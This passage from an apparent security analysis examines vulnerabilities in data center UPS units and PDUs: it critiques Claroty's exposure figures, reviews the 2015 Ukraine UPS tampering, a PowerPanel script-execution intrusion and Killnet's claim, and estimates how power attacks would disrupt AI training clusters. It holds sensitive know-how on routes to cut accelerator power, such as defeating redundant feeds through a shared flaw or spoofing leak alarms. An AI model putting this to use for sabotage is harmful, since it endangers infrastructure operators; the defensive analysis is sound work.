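Claroty doesn't explain how it chose the facilities, how many there were or when it collected the data. In the methodology note of its press release, Claroty (2026), the company says only that its researchers and data scientists did the work. Claroty sells software that makes inventories of such devices, so the data probably comes from its customers. Those customers may take security more seriously than other owners, or they may have bought the software because their networks were hard to manage. The percentages may therefore not apply to data centers in general, and are even less likely to apply to small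 offices with a single UPS.

The 86% figure for insecure protocols mostly reflects Modbus. It supports Weiss's complaint that the problem goes beyond passwords, but some units may only report readings over Modbus, and Claroty does not say how many accept commands that affect the power.

Claroty's *Data Center Exposures and the Pathways Putting Data Center Assets at Risk* defines a known exploited vulnerability as a flaw that attackers have used in a publicly disclosed attack. That attack could have been on a different product, as with the Erlang/OTP flaw in the Galaxy units, so the 101 UPS units with such flaws, about 0.6% of the total, were not necessarily attacked themselves. The count would also leave out units with other serious flaws, such as a Smart-UPS that has only the TLStorm flaws.

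#### What "one hop away" means

Claroty reports that 41% of PDUs are one hop away from a risky connection to the public internet. These PDUs are not online themselves, but each is next to a system that is. Claroty describes that system as "internet-exposed" in some places and as making "risky outbound connections" in others.

An outsider can try to log in to an exposed system directly. A system that only makes outbound connections, for example to download updates, may be behind a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic. An attacker would then have to compromise it another way, perhaps by tampering with a download or tricking an employee. Claroty does not say what makes an outbound connection risky.

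If a monitoring server reads the load on a PDU and also sends reports to a cloud service, the PDU could count as one hop away. To switch off an outlet, an attacker would have to take over the server and send a command that the network lets through and the PDU accepts. Getting the PDU to accept it might require an account with control rights or a suitable flaw. If the server has permission only to read the load, the attacker may get no further than the readings.

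If the server also manages the outlets, it probably already has the necessary password, so taking over the server could be enough to cut the power. The one-hop figure counts both situations together. Claroty does not report testing whether an attacker could cross that hop to a PDU, so the 41% is best read as the share of PDUs whose network connections are worth checking. The other 59% are not necessarily safe, since intruders often move through several machines before reaching their target.

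Claroty goes further and writes that an attacker could use PDUs to cause "systemic hardware damage across thousands of customer payloads", but describes no experiment that supports this. The report gives no one-hop figure for UPS units and no figures on flaws or firmware for PDUs, so readers cannot use it to work out how many devices are both close to an internet connection and easy to attack.

#### Figures that do not match

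Claroty's figures for directly exposed data center infrastructure devices are inconsistent. It states that 0.4% are exposed, but its count of 993 out of 174,577 is 0.57%. Both figures are below 1%.

The totals for some types of device also differ between tables. Power monitoring systems number 29,954 in one table and 30,610 in another, a difference of about 2%. Building management systems, which control cooling and other services, number 39,335 in one and 66,395 in another, with 266 and 369 directly exposed. Claroty does not explain the difference. It describes building management systems as operational technology in one passage and as data center infrastructure in another, so the larger total may combine devices from both categories.

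Claroty's descriptions of the 41% vary too. In the report, it covers PDUs one hop away, while in the press release and blog post it also covers directly exposed PDUs. Adding the 14 exposed PDUs to the 2,668 raises the share only from 41.1% to 41.4%, so 41% fits both descriptions. The totals for PDUs and UPS units each appear in only one table, so readers cannot check them against another figure in the report.

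## Intrusions in which attackers used UPS equipment

Published accounts of three events outside CISA's 2022 warning are more specific about what intruders do once they get in, though the evidence for them varies a great deal. The warning gave no such details, and owners cannot learn them from counts of exposed devices.

| Event | What the attackers did, or claimed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity companies, December 2015 | Scheduled UPS units at the companies' own sites to cut power to servers | Good for the tampering, poor for its effect |
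| PowerPanel intrusion, published November 2026 | Used UPS software to run programs on a central Windows server | Good for the method, none for how the attacker got in |
| Killnet's claim, April 2026 | Claimed access to 120,000 UPS units | Unverified |

### The Ukrainian electricity companies

On December 23, 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power outage. The US government later attributed it to Russian state hackers.

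Two public accounts describe what the attackers did to UPS units. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) draws on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organizations. ICS-CERT, a government team that later became part of CISA, issued it as an alert on February 25. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information, and SANS, which trains security specialists, published *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) on March 18.

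#### From an email to the UPS

The attackers began by emailing Word and Excel documents to the distributors' employees. Opening one and enabling its macros (small programs inside the document) installed BlackEnergy 3, malicious software that gave the attackers remote access to the office network. E-ISAC and SANS believe the attackers got in more than six months before the blackout. The attackers then used stolen passwords to log in to the companies' VPNs, which apparently required only a password, and through them reached the network that controlled the grid.

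The source of the passwords is less clear. E-ISAC and SANS think the attackers used BlackEnergy 3 to record employees' keystrokes. In an update on March 7, ICS-CERT (2016) wrote only that the attackers had obtained the credentials "via unknown means".

While exploring the network of at least one distributor, the attackers found a connected UPS. They changed its settings so that the planned blackout would also affect power in the company's buildings or server rooms. According to CISA, they did this by using the remote management interface to schedule disconnections of server UPS units.

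#### What the UPS shutdown added

Once a UPS has turned off its output on command, neither its battery nor a generator feeding it can power a control room's servers during a blackout. Neither account names the make of UPS in Ukraine. If the output stayed off until someone turned it back on, as it does after one of APC's shutdown commands, staff would have had to look for the UPS during the emergency.

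Scheduling the shutdown also meant the attackers did not need a working connection when it took effect. This would have been useful because they were about to wipe computers on the same networks.

The attackers did several other things to slow the repairs:

- They took over the operators' workstations and locked the operators out.
- They ran KillDisk, a program that erases files and stops a computer from starting.
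- They corrupted the firmware of converters that carried commands from the control room to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely.
- They flooded at least one company's call center with thousands of calls.

CISA concluded that the attackers scheduled the UPS shutdowns to interfere with restoring power. E-ISAC and SANS classify the shutdowns, like the phone calls, as a supporting attack. Customers lost power because the attackers opened breakers, and would have lost it even if every UPS had worked normally.

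The attackers wrote malicious firmware for the converters, so they were evidently able to do this for small embedded devices. E-ISAC and SANS are highly confident that the attackers tested their tools beforehand. Neither account mentions altered firmware in the UPS, whose management interface already let the attackers do what they wanted. E-ISAC and SANS saw no exploit code anywhere in the incident. The attackers needed access to the interface but did not need a software flaw, so an owner who had installed every available update could have suffered the same shutdown.

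#### How good the evidence is

The US team could not independently review technical evidence, so it wrote in its alert that the attackers "reportedly" scheduled the disconnections. It did find that the interviews and some documents supported one another. E-ISAC and SANS gave the attack as a whole their highest credibility rating, five out of five, and SANS staff had privately seen some of the technical data. However, they lacked enough forensic evidence to prove that the attackers had made sure the UPS changes were ready before the attack. Their analysis also relies partly on the US alert, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

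The attackers therefore very likely tampered with at least one UPS, but the effect of the tampering is much less certain. Neither account gives the number of servers that lost power or how long they were without it. The distributors restored service within hours by switching to manual operation, which would have made them less dependent on the control-room servers.

All three companies were still working under constraints two months later, probably more because of the wiped computers and ruined converters than the UPS shutdowns. Staff can turn a UPS back on, but they have to rebuild or replace the other equipment.

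### PowerPanel on a domain controller

Symantec's *Behind the Power Outage* (2026) describes an attacker who used CyberPower's UPS software, PowerPanel Business, to take control of a company's network. The software, which CyberPower aims at small and medium-sized businesses, was running on a domain controller. This server checks logins across a Windows network and stores the credentials of every account.

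Owners install shutdown software like PowerPanel on the machines that a sudden loss of power could harm most. These include domain controllers, file servers, database servers and virtual server hosts. Symantec points out that intruders most want to control these same systems.

PowerPanel's service runs as SYSTEM, a built-in Windows account with almost unlimited rights over the machine. An administrator can set PowerPanel to run a script when it detects an event such as a voltage sag or a power failure, for example to close applications in a safe order. The service starts the script, so the script's commands also run with SYSTEM rights.

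The attack that Symantec reconstructed went roughly as follows:

1. The attacker uploaded scripts to the domain controller through PowerPanel's web console.
2. PowerPanel's service ran the scripts as SYSTEM.
3. The scripts downloaded other tools and went after the database of accounts.
4. The attacker used the same route to start a hidden program that kept running on the server.

The attacker revised the scripts step by step until the data collection worked. The attacker could presumably make PowerPanel run a script on demand, because waiting for a real power failure before each attempt would have taken too long.

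An intruder with a copy of the account database can try to recover passwords or pose as other users throughout the network. Changing the PowerPanel password afterwards would not prevent either.

The method is also hard to notice. The attacker did not have to exploit a memory error or add a new Windows service or scheduled task. In the server's logs, the commands appear to come from a power management program, so security staff might mistake them for a normal response to a power problem. The attacker also named the scripts to resemble PowerPanel's own files.

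#### Possible ways in

The attacker needed access to the web console to upload scripts. Symantec lists three kinds of published flaw and stolen credentials as possible ways to get that access, but does not establish which the attacker used.

| Possible way in | How it works | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials | The programmers wrote a fixed login into the software | An update that removes the login |
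| Default administrator password | The owner never changed the password that came with the product | A new password |
| Path traversal in file uploads | The sender can place a file outside the intended folder | An update that checks the destination |
| Stolen administrator credentials | The attacker logs in as a real administrator | Limits on who can reach the console, or a second login factor if the product supports one |

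Path traversal is especially dangerous in a product like PowerPanel, which can run the files in its script folder as commands. A misplaced file in most other folders does nothing.

If the attacker had stolen an administrator's password, the rest of the attack required no flaw, because running scripts is a documented feature of PowerPanel. Updating the software would then have made no difference. It also matters which CyberPower product a security notice covers, because the flaws that Trellix disclosed in 2023 were in PowerPanel Enterprise, a separate program for managing data centers.

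It is also uncertain how far into the network the attacker already was. If the console was open to the internet, PowerPanel might have been the first way in. If only machines inside the company could reach it, the attacker had already broken in elsewhere and used PowerPanel to gain control of the domain. Either way, access to a UPS program could give someone the credentials of everyone in the company.

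#### Why the attacker left the power alone

Symantec reported credential theft and a hidden program but no interference with the power. The attacker could probably have shut down the UPS, since PowerPanel is designed to manage it. That would have turned off the server the attacker was stealing from and alerted the owner.

Armis had suggested that intruders might alter UPS firmware to keep long-term access to a network. The PowerPanel attacker instead put the hidden program on the Windows server, where it was closer to the valuable data and the attacker did not need to know how the UPS worked.

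The PowerPanel software ran on this domain controller, so putting UPS management cards on a separate network would not have protected the server. The owner would also have had to restrict access to the web console.

Although Symantec sells security software and so has an interest in publicizing new threats, it has direct evidence of the method. It traced the attacker's commands back to PowerPanel's service and found that a script had passed from the web server's temporary storage into the script folder. This single intrusion does not show how often attackers use the method. Other shutdown programs also need extensive rights, and some let administrators add their own commands, so the same method might work with them.

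### Killnet's claim about Alpha Technologies

In April 2026, the threat intelligence company Vecert reported that Killnet, a Russian group that attacks for political reasons, had attacked STOR, a French data center, and Alpha Technologies, which supplies backup power systems. Vecert said the attackers had taken energy and monitoring data and claimed access to 120,000 UPS units on 6,000 networks, the largest number in any account of UPS intrusions.

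Claroty repeated this in its July report on data centers, with a link to a post by Vecert on X. It called the event "a significant breach with potential global impact". The figure of 120,000 therefore comes from the attackers, and its use by Claroty and Vecert is not independent confirmation.

Claroty also reproduces an image from the attackers that shows control screens with the status and location of equipment. The caption refers to "alleged control", which is more cautious wording than in the main text. Even if the image is genuine, it does not prove that the attackers could control the equipment, because they might have had only a read-only account.

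The number is also more than seven times the number of UPS units in Claroty's own sample of large data centers. Breaking into 6,000 networks one at a time would take an enormous effort. If the figure has any basis, Killnet more likely got in through a central monitoring service that many customers share, like Dataprobe's cloud. But Claroty does not say how Killnet got in or whether it could send commands to any of the units.

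Many of the units might not be in data centers. Alpha, a product line of the US battery and power equipment company EnerSys, is best known for backup power in cable and telephone networks, often in roadside cabinets. Switching off those units during a power cut could interrupt phone and internet service for whole neighborhoods, but it would not shut down a data center.

Neither EnerSys nor STOR appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the claim. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since companies often decline to comment on both false claims and real break-ins. Claroty describes no outage connected with the attack.

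Killnet's record is a reason for doubt. When the group reappeared after months of silence, it claimed to have hacked Ukraine's drone-tracking system and helped Russian forces destroy several radar stations. The Record's *Russian hacker group Killnet returns with new identity* reports that Russian media heavily promoted this claim, along with unverified video and maps, but independent analysts had not confirmed it. The group had also changed since its earlier attacks, so its past activity may be weak evidence of what the people now using the name can do.

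Other pro-Russian groups have claimed attacks on equipment without offering proof. In the autumn of 2026, someone attacked commercial freezers in Europe and the United States. *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?* (Shakirov, 2026) reports that NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest took credit only after someone else had suggested that they were responsible. The BBC and Cybernews reported the claim. Shakirov first accused reporters of misunderstanding the groups, then accepted that the groups had made the claim but still considered it false.

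CISA (2025) and agencies from several other countries report that pro-Russian hacktivists sometimes get into industrial control devices through poorly protected remote-desktop connections. The agencies rate these attacks as less sophisticated and less damaging than those of advanced groups, which are often state-backed. They name four hacktivist groups as examples, including NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest but not Killnet.

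Someone who gets in through a remote-desktop connection can see and capture the operator's screen, so Killnet plausibly had access to some monitoring screens for Alpha equipment. No published evidence supports the claim that it could control 120,000 UPS units.

### Has anyone cut a data center's power this way?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker cutting the power to a commercial data center through its UPS units or PDUs. The attack in Ukraine comes closest, since E-ISAC and SANS write that the tampering could affect the power in a company's "data centers/closets". But these were an electricity distributor's own server rooms, and neither account establishes what equipment lost power. Weiss suggested that the British Airways failure and the OVH fire might have been cyberattacks, but physical explanations are more likely for both.

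Attacks on other industrial equipment are better documented. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) reports an unprecedented number of publications that quarter about targeted attacks on industrial control systems. It highlights an attack that made a refrigeration unit at an Israeli food processing plant fail and release refrigerant into the air. It also covers intruders who stole project files from industrial controllers in the United States and falsified the data that operators saw. It includes no attack on a UPS and does not mention Killnet's claim from the same quarter.

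In one campaign in the overview, attackers scanned the internet for devices that use Modbus and tried to disable some of them. Many UPS units use Modbus, so a few could have been among the targets, but the researchers who described the campaign did not assess its effects.

Attackers who want to shut down a data center may prefer to destroy its data. Blackjack, a Ukrainian hacking group, claimed it had taken down the Russian data center OwenCloud with help from Ukraine's security service, DatacenterDynamics reported. The group said it destroyed 300 terabytes of data on 400 virtual and 42 physical servers. The Kyiv Independent, which published the first details, could not verify this.

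Erased data can take weeks to restore, and some may be lost permanently. After a power cut, staff can often switch the equipment back on, though they may have to repair damaged files. Ransomware groups have a further reason to leave the power on, because they make money by encrypting or stealing data, which requires running servers. In Ukraine, the UPS shutdown was more useful to the attackers than it would usually be, because it coincided with a blackout they had caused.

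The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. Data center owners seldom publish a full explanation of an outage, particularly when customers might sue. An intruder may also be able to delete the event log, which was possible on the exposed Smart-UPS that Cyble found.

Even an intact UPS log may not show whether a shutdown was an attack or a mistake. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password and turns off the output, the UPS may record the same event as it would if an administrator clicked the wrong button. APC's status codes identify the port but not the sender. An investigator would usually need records from other machines on the network.

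## Which of these devices feed AI accelerator racks

An AI accelerator rack is a cabinet of servers built around GPUs or similar chips for training and running AI models. The Smart-UPS units that Armis attacked and the iBoot-PDU are too small to power one. Three other groups of products with disclosed flaws could: large Vertiv UPS units with IS-UNITY cards, Schneider Electric's Galaxy UPS units, and rack PDUs from Raritan and Server Technology.

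How a data hall distributes power determines which of these devices matter there. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI accelerators, publishes designs for air-cooled racks that use rack PDUs and for denser, liquid-cooled racks that don't.

### Air-cooled racks of eight-GPU servers

The DGX B300 is a server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA rates it at 14.5 kW and fits it with 12 power supplies, which take 200 to 240 volts AC. In NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a rack holds four of these servers and three rack PDUs, and draws about 56 kW.

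Power reaches the rack from the building's UPS through a floor-standing distribution cabinet or a busway (enclosed metal bars that usually run overhead). NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* for the earlier DGX H100 lists three-phase power at 415 volts as the preferred supply. The rack PDU divides this into 240-volt single-phase circuits. NVIDIA requires a facility-level UPS and a generator behind every feed, but does not specify how long the batteries must last.

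An intruder who controlled a switched PDU in one of these racks could turn off GPU servers directly. However, NVIDIA asks only for PDUs with remote monitoring and an interface for automation, so an owner could choose a model that cannot turn its outlets on or off.

NVIDIA recommends PDUs from Raritan, Vertiv's Geist brand or Server Technology "whenever possible". Raritan and Server Technology PDUs had the file-overwriting flaw disclosed in July 2026. Of the disclosed PDU flaws, this one has the closest link to AI racks, though an attacker needs a login to exploit it and may not gain control of the outlets.

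### Liquid-cooled NVL72 racks

An NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs so closely that they can work as one large processor. Electricity passes from the UPS to an overhead busway, then through thick flexible cables, called whips, into power shelves. These are trays of power supplies that convert AC to about 54 volts DC for the whole rack. A copper busbar at the back carries the DC to the servers, so the rack needs no outlet strip.

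| | Rack of four DGX B300 servers | GB300 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 72 |
| Power | About 56 kW | About 142 kW |
| Supply to the rack | 415 V AC | 415 or 480 V AC |
| Equipment feeding the servers | Three rack PDUs | Up to eight power shelves |
| Voltage at the servers | 200–240 V AC | About 54 V DC |

The 142 kW figure comes from a design Vertiv announced in ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform*. Newer racks can draw more. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, lists a capacity of up to 330 kW for the power equipment in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and 570 kW for the next generation.

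The two designs overlap somewhat, because NVIDIA also sells a DGX B300 that runs from a 54-volt busbar. That version uses power shelves instead of rack PDUs, even though the servers are air-cooled.

The main battery backup in both designs is the facility UPS. Vera Rubin racks can also have batteries in a separate cabinet nearby, called a power rack. Huntington and Tu describe a set of four battery units that supplies 80 kW for 60 seconds. A compute rack drawing the full 330 kW would need five such sets to run for a minute. Each power supply in the power rack also stores 1,200 joules to smooth sudden changes in load. At the supply's full output of 18.3 kW, this energy lasts only about 0.07 seconds (1,200 J ÷ 18,300 W).

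### Where the flawed products fit

Armis worked with Smart-UPS models rated at 750 and 1,500 VA. The table shows how many it would take to match the power draw of AI equipment, generously assuming that each volt-ampere delivers a full watt.

| Load | Power | 750 VA units | 1,500 VA units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DGX B300 server | 14.5 kW | 20 | 10 |
| Rack of four DGX B300 servers | 56 kW | 75 | 38 |
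| GB300 NVL72 rack | 142 kW | 190 | 95 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at full capacity | 330 kW | 440 | 220 |

Nobody would power an AI accelerator rack from Smart-UPS units. The largest Smart-UPS Ultra models, at 20 kW, could run a single DGX B300, so a laboratory or small company with one such server might use them. In a large AI hall, forged Smart-UPS firmware would threaten supporting equipment rather than the accelerators' power.

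#### The Vertiv cards

The login bypass in Vertiv's cards matters more for large halls. Claroty chose the IS-UNITY-DP and RDU101 because they are Vertiv's most popular models, but the two cards serve different equipment.

Vertiv says the IS-UNITY cards work with most of its UPS and cooling products. Version 8.0.0.2 of the card's firmware has the login bypass, and its release notes list small UPS units such as the GXT4 as well as large lines such as the EXL S1, the Trinergy Cube and the NX of 225 to 600 kVA. A 600 kVA unit could supply four GB300 NVL72 racks, at 568 kW in total. An intruder who turned off its output could affect 288 GPUs, unless other feeds took over the load.

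The RDU101 card gives web access to Liebert GXT5 units, according to Dell, which sells it. The GXT5 is a smaller UPS, better suited to a few servers or a network cabinet than to an NVL72 rack, so the same flaw could have very different effects depending on which card the attacker found.

The release notes also list many cooling units. In Vertiv's *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs* (2024), a design for GB200 NVL72 racks, air-cooling units remove 28% of the heat and liquid cooling removes the rest. An attacker who got into the card in one of those air-cooling units might be able to change the unit's settings, but Claroty did not test the card with cooling equipment.

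The design documents show that the equipment is the right size for an AI hall, but they don't prove that any particular hall has a vulnerable card. Only a site inventory can show which UPS and card a hall has and whether the fix is installed. The same applies to Schneider Electric's Galaxy units.

#### Racks that support the accelerators

AI halls also contain racks without accelerators. NVIDIA's example management rack holds network switches, management servers and storage. Vertiv's design has 48 accelerator racks at 130 kW and 48 support racks at 14 kW. Each support rack has two 30-amp rack PDUs, while the accelerator racks use power shelves.

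Switched PDUs are useful for remotely restarting equipment in support racks, and an iBoot or one of Eaton's unpatched Tripp Lite PDUs could power a few devices there. Small UPS units are less likely inside the hall because the facility UPS already protects the support racks. They are more plausible in network closets elsewhere in the building, or at a small site with no central UPS.

An inventory that covered only the accelerator racks would miss all of this equipment, even though the GPUs may depend on it.

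### What redundant feeds protect against

Data centers usually give each server two power feeds, A and B, so that it keeps running if one fails. Each feed runs from a separate UPS, through separate distribution equipment, to half of the server's power supplies. An attacker would have to cut both feeds to shut the server down, unless half the supplies are too few to run it.

Ordinary A and B feeds are enough for the DGX B300, which needs six of its 12 power supplies. They also suit a similar eight-GPU server from Supermicro, which has four supplies, two of them spare.

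The older DGX H100 has six power supplies and needs four to run. If the supplies are split evenly across two feeds, losing either feed leaves only three, and the server shuts down. NVIDIA therefore calls two feeds unacceptable for this server and requires three, with two supplies on each. It still accepts two feeds for management racks.

In NVIDIA's common arrangement for the DGX H100, two of the rack's three PDUs share an upstream UPS. Turning off that UPS cuts power to four of the six power supplies in every server in the rack. NVIDIA advises alternating the pattern, so that one rack depends mainly on UPS A and the next on UPS B. This balances the load, but an attacker who shut down either UPS would still turn off about half the racks. NVIDIA warns that losing one server halts the whole training job, so any job using servers in those racks would stop. Three independent UPS systems would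 prevent this, though NVIDIA notes that many data centers are not built to provide them.

The DGX B300 design also has three rack PDUs. If each feeds four of a server's power supplies, an attacker who turned off two PDUs would leave the server with four supplies and 12.8 kW of capacity. The server needs 14.5 kW at full load, and NVIDIA requires six supplies. A lightly loaded server might keep running, since NVIDIA says the system can start with three supplies.

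Liquid-cooled halls often use a "4-to-make-3" arrangement, in which four feeds share the load and any three can carry it. Huntington and Tu call this the current standard for NVIDIA's dense racks. An attacker would have to cut at least two of the four feeds to leave a fully loaded rack short of power. In Vertiv's design, four 1,200 kVA UPS units supply two groups of racks that together draw about 2.3 MW.

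#### When both feeds have the same flaw

Redundant feeds work well against independent faults. If each feed were down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be down together only 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). This calculation does not apply to an attack, because if UPS A and UPS B have the same vulnerable card, someone who has broken into one can use the same method on the other.

Redundant power feeds stop protecting the servers when an attacker can reach and get into the equipment on every necessary feed. Identical units on one management network, with the same flaw or password, offer little protection. Putting them on separate networks with different passwords may still protect the servers if the attacker can reach only one network.

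Buying from different manufacturers helps only if the products do not share the vulnerable code. Raritan and Server Technology PDUs had the same file-overwriting flaw, and the Treck and Erlang/OTP flaws affected products from many companies. A management server that stores passwords for the equipment on both feeds can also expose both, even if the equipment comes from different manufacturers.

### Controllers inside the power shelves

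Each power shelf in an NVL72 rack contains a networked computer called a power management controller, which has a network address and a login, according to NVIDIA's manual for Mission Control, its software for running AI clusters. Mission Control reads the voltage, current and temperature of each power supply through Redfish, a standard web-based protocol for managing servers. In the manual's example configuration, the software only monitors the shelf and has no power control set up for it.

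Administrators can also install new firmware over the network in both the controller and the power supplies. NVIDIA (2025) warns that updating a supply temporarily turns it off, and recommends leaving the rack idle during updates. Someone with an administrator's login could therefore probably affect the rack's power even without a software flaw. The update instructions for the shelves do not indicate whether the controller checks firmware for a manufacturer's signature, a protection that Smart-UPS units lacked.

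No flaw in these controllers appears to be public as of December 2026. This is weak evidence that they are secure, because the racks are expensive and few independent researchers have access to one. The market is also concentrated. Delta makes the shelves in NVIDIA's DGX GB200 racks, and Lenovo Press lists Delta and Liteon versions for Lenovo's GB300 NVL72. A serious flaw in either company's controller could affect every shelf in a rack, and therefore all of its feeds at once.

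The batteries in the power rack are even newer. Huntington and Tu put the start of production in the third quarter of 2026, so outside researchers have probably had little chance to test them.

#### A safety system that can cut every feed

Liquid cooling adds another way to turn off a rack. NVIDIA's cluster software exchanges messages about leaks with the building management system, which can disconnect a rack's electricity and coolant. Under the default rules in the Mission Control manual, one or two leaking devices lose power individually. If three devices leak in the same rack, the software turns off the whole rack and requests its isolation. Further rules extend the shutdown to a row at five leaking devices, a room at seven and a building at 11.

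The shutdown is a sensible precaution because water and high currents are dangerous together, but it applies however many feeds the rack has. If an attacker could make the software accept false leak reports, redundant UPS units would not keep the servers on. No demonstration of this has been published, and NVIDIA's software supports passwords and certificates for the connection. The building management system is still worth including in a list of devices that can cut power to accelerators.

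### The move to 800 volts DC

Racks will soon need more current than a 54-volt busbar can practically carry. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 1 MW rack would need about 18,500 amps at 54 volts but only 1,250 amps at 800 volts. NVIDIA estimates that at 54 volts, such a rack would need up to 200 kg of copper busbar.

NVIDIA plans to convert AC to 800 volts DC outside the compute rack, in progressively larger equipment:

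| Equipment | What it supplies | Approximate capacity | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rack | Neighboring compute racks | 660 kW | Second half of 2026 |
| Power center | A row or cluster | Up to 2 MW | From the third quarter of 2027 |
| DC power block | A data hall | 4.8 MW or more | Later facilities |

The change will be gradual. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* notes that most existing AI facilities were designed for AC, and the power rack plugs into that supply. Huntington and Tu expect the two systems to coexist.

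The new design removes the rack PDU from the path to the accelerators, which eliminates the risk that someone will switch off individual outlets. But each large converter supplies more GPUs. A 2 MW power center could feed six racks at 330 kW, so an attacker who shut it down would affect 432 GPUs if no other source took over. Huntington and Tu plan for such failures by using four power centers where three would be enough.

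The converter's firmware would also become more important because, as in a double-conversion UPS, electronics would continuously produce the voltage that the racks receive. The designs include protective relays and fast breakers, which might disconnect the load if the voltage went wrong, depending on how independent they were of the converter's software.

Huntington and Tu say that one type of rectifier for the power center is derived from existing UPS systems. If manufacturers also reuse the UPS network cards, flaws like Vertiv's login bypass could carry over into the new equipment.

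## What power cycling or altered firmware could do to accelerator racks

An attacker who turned off one accelerator rack could stop a training job that was using hundreds of racks. Companies that train large models have published detailed records of accidental interruptions, so the time lost to a power cut is fairly easy to estimate. It is much less certain whether repeated cuts or distorted power would damage the hardware.

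### A single cut

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In synchronous training, the usual method, GPUs each do a share of the step, then exchange results before starting the next one. If one GPU goes offline, the others wait for its results until the software detects the fault, ends the job and restarts it on working machines.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs, and that a single GPU failure could force the whole job to restart. Turning off a rack would also stop the job, but the operator would have more machines to replace and might have fewer saved copies of the work.

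#### The cost in GPU-hours

A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the other data it needs to continue. After a cut, it has to repeat whatever it did since the last checkpoint. Consider a job on 16,384 GPUs that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 20 minutes to restart. Assume that the latest checkpoint survives, that replacement machines are available and that the cut comes at a random moment. On average, the job is then 15 minutes past its last checkpoint:

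Time lost = 15 + 20 = 35 minutes

Computing lost = 16,384 GPUs × 35 ÷ 60 hours ≈ 9,560 GPU-hours

The loss could range from 20 minutes, if the cut came just after a checkpoint, to 50 minutes, if it came just before one. Repeated work makes up 4,096 of the 9,560 GPU-hours, and the rest is time the GPUs spend waiting for the restart. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, gives the same 4,096 GPU-hours for a failure at this scale.

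*Checkmate* estimates that the work Meta repeated after 419 failures would cost up to $15 million at Google's cloud prices, or about $8.74 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the power cut in the example would cost about $84,000. A company that owns its GPUs would probably lose less.

The example optimistically assumes that the job returns to full speed at once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a 21.9-day training run by the AI company Reflection on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. After an interruption, the job took a median of 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, about half the restart time assumed above. But it then needed a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart sets the job back by roughly an hour. These slow recoveries lowered the job's average speed by about a seventh.

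#### Which checkpoints survive

The fastest checkpoints are in the servers' own memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. The system keeps copies in the memory and on the solid-state drives of both the original machine and a second one.

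If one machine fails, the job can restart from the copy in the other's memory. If both lose power at once, the memory copies are lost, and nobody can read the drives until power returns. The system chooses a second machine that works on a different part of the job, but that machine may be on the same UPS.

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps frequent checkpoints in the memory of two neighboring servers and occasional full ones in remote storage, in case a whole rack is lost. Both servers are in the same rack because copying within a rack is faster and rack failures are rare. If that rack loses power, only the remote copy remains.

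This trade-off is sensible when failures are accidental, but an attacker who controlled the rack's power could cause the rare failure at will. The system still recovered from rack failures 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as its competitors, but Han and colleagues tested it on only 16 GPUs, so the result may not hold for thousands.

Reflection's checkpointing service can finish writing a checkpoint to storage after the training job crashes. But the service runs on the same servers as the job, so a power cut would stop both, and the job would have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

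#### What spare machines change

With enough spare machines, a job can restart without waiting for the power to return. Wan and colleagues choose the number of spares to be enough in 99% of cases, assuming that machines fail independently.

Suppose a job uses 1,200 eight-GPU servers and each has a 0.5% chance of failing on a given day (an invented rate). On average, six would fail, and 12 spares would be enough on 99% of days. An attacker who turned off a rack of four servers would use up a third of the spares. Unless other feeds took over, turning off a UPS that fed ten such racks would remove 40 servers, so the job could not restart at full size.

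Reflection uses 16 of the 18 servers in each NVL72 rack and keeps the other two as spares. This works well when one server fails, but turning off the rack turns off its spares too. Reflection's scheduler can take machines from less important jobs, so it might find a replacement rack.

In Google's Ironwood system, four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 racks and leave 16 as spares, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). A spare rack could replace one that had lost power, unless the same power cut had affected both.

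A job can also be designed to continue without some of its GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta divides a job into 10 to 20 replicas. Each replica is a group of thousands of GPUs that holds a full copy of the model and trains on part of the data. If one replica fails, the others pause and then continue, and the failed replica later copies the current model from a healthy one. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the pause from ten minutes to three.

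All the GPUs in a replica are in the same building or part of a building, so turning off one UPS would probably affect only one replica. An attacker who stopped every replica would force the job to restart from a checkpoint in remote storage. Meta's system saves one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds per step.

#### Losing only part of the power

A partial loss of power may slow a job without stopping it. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) lists a failed power feed among the faults that reduce training speed but do not crash the server. IBM also sometimes caps GPUs at about 150 watts instead of 400, presumably so that a server can run on its remaining power supplies.

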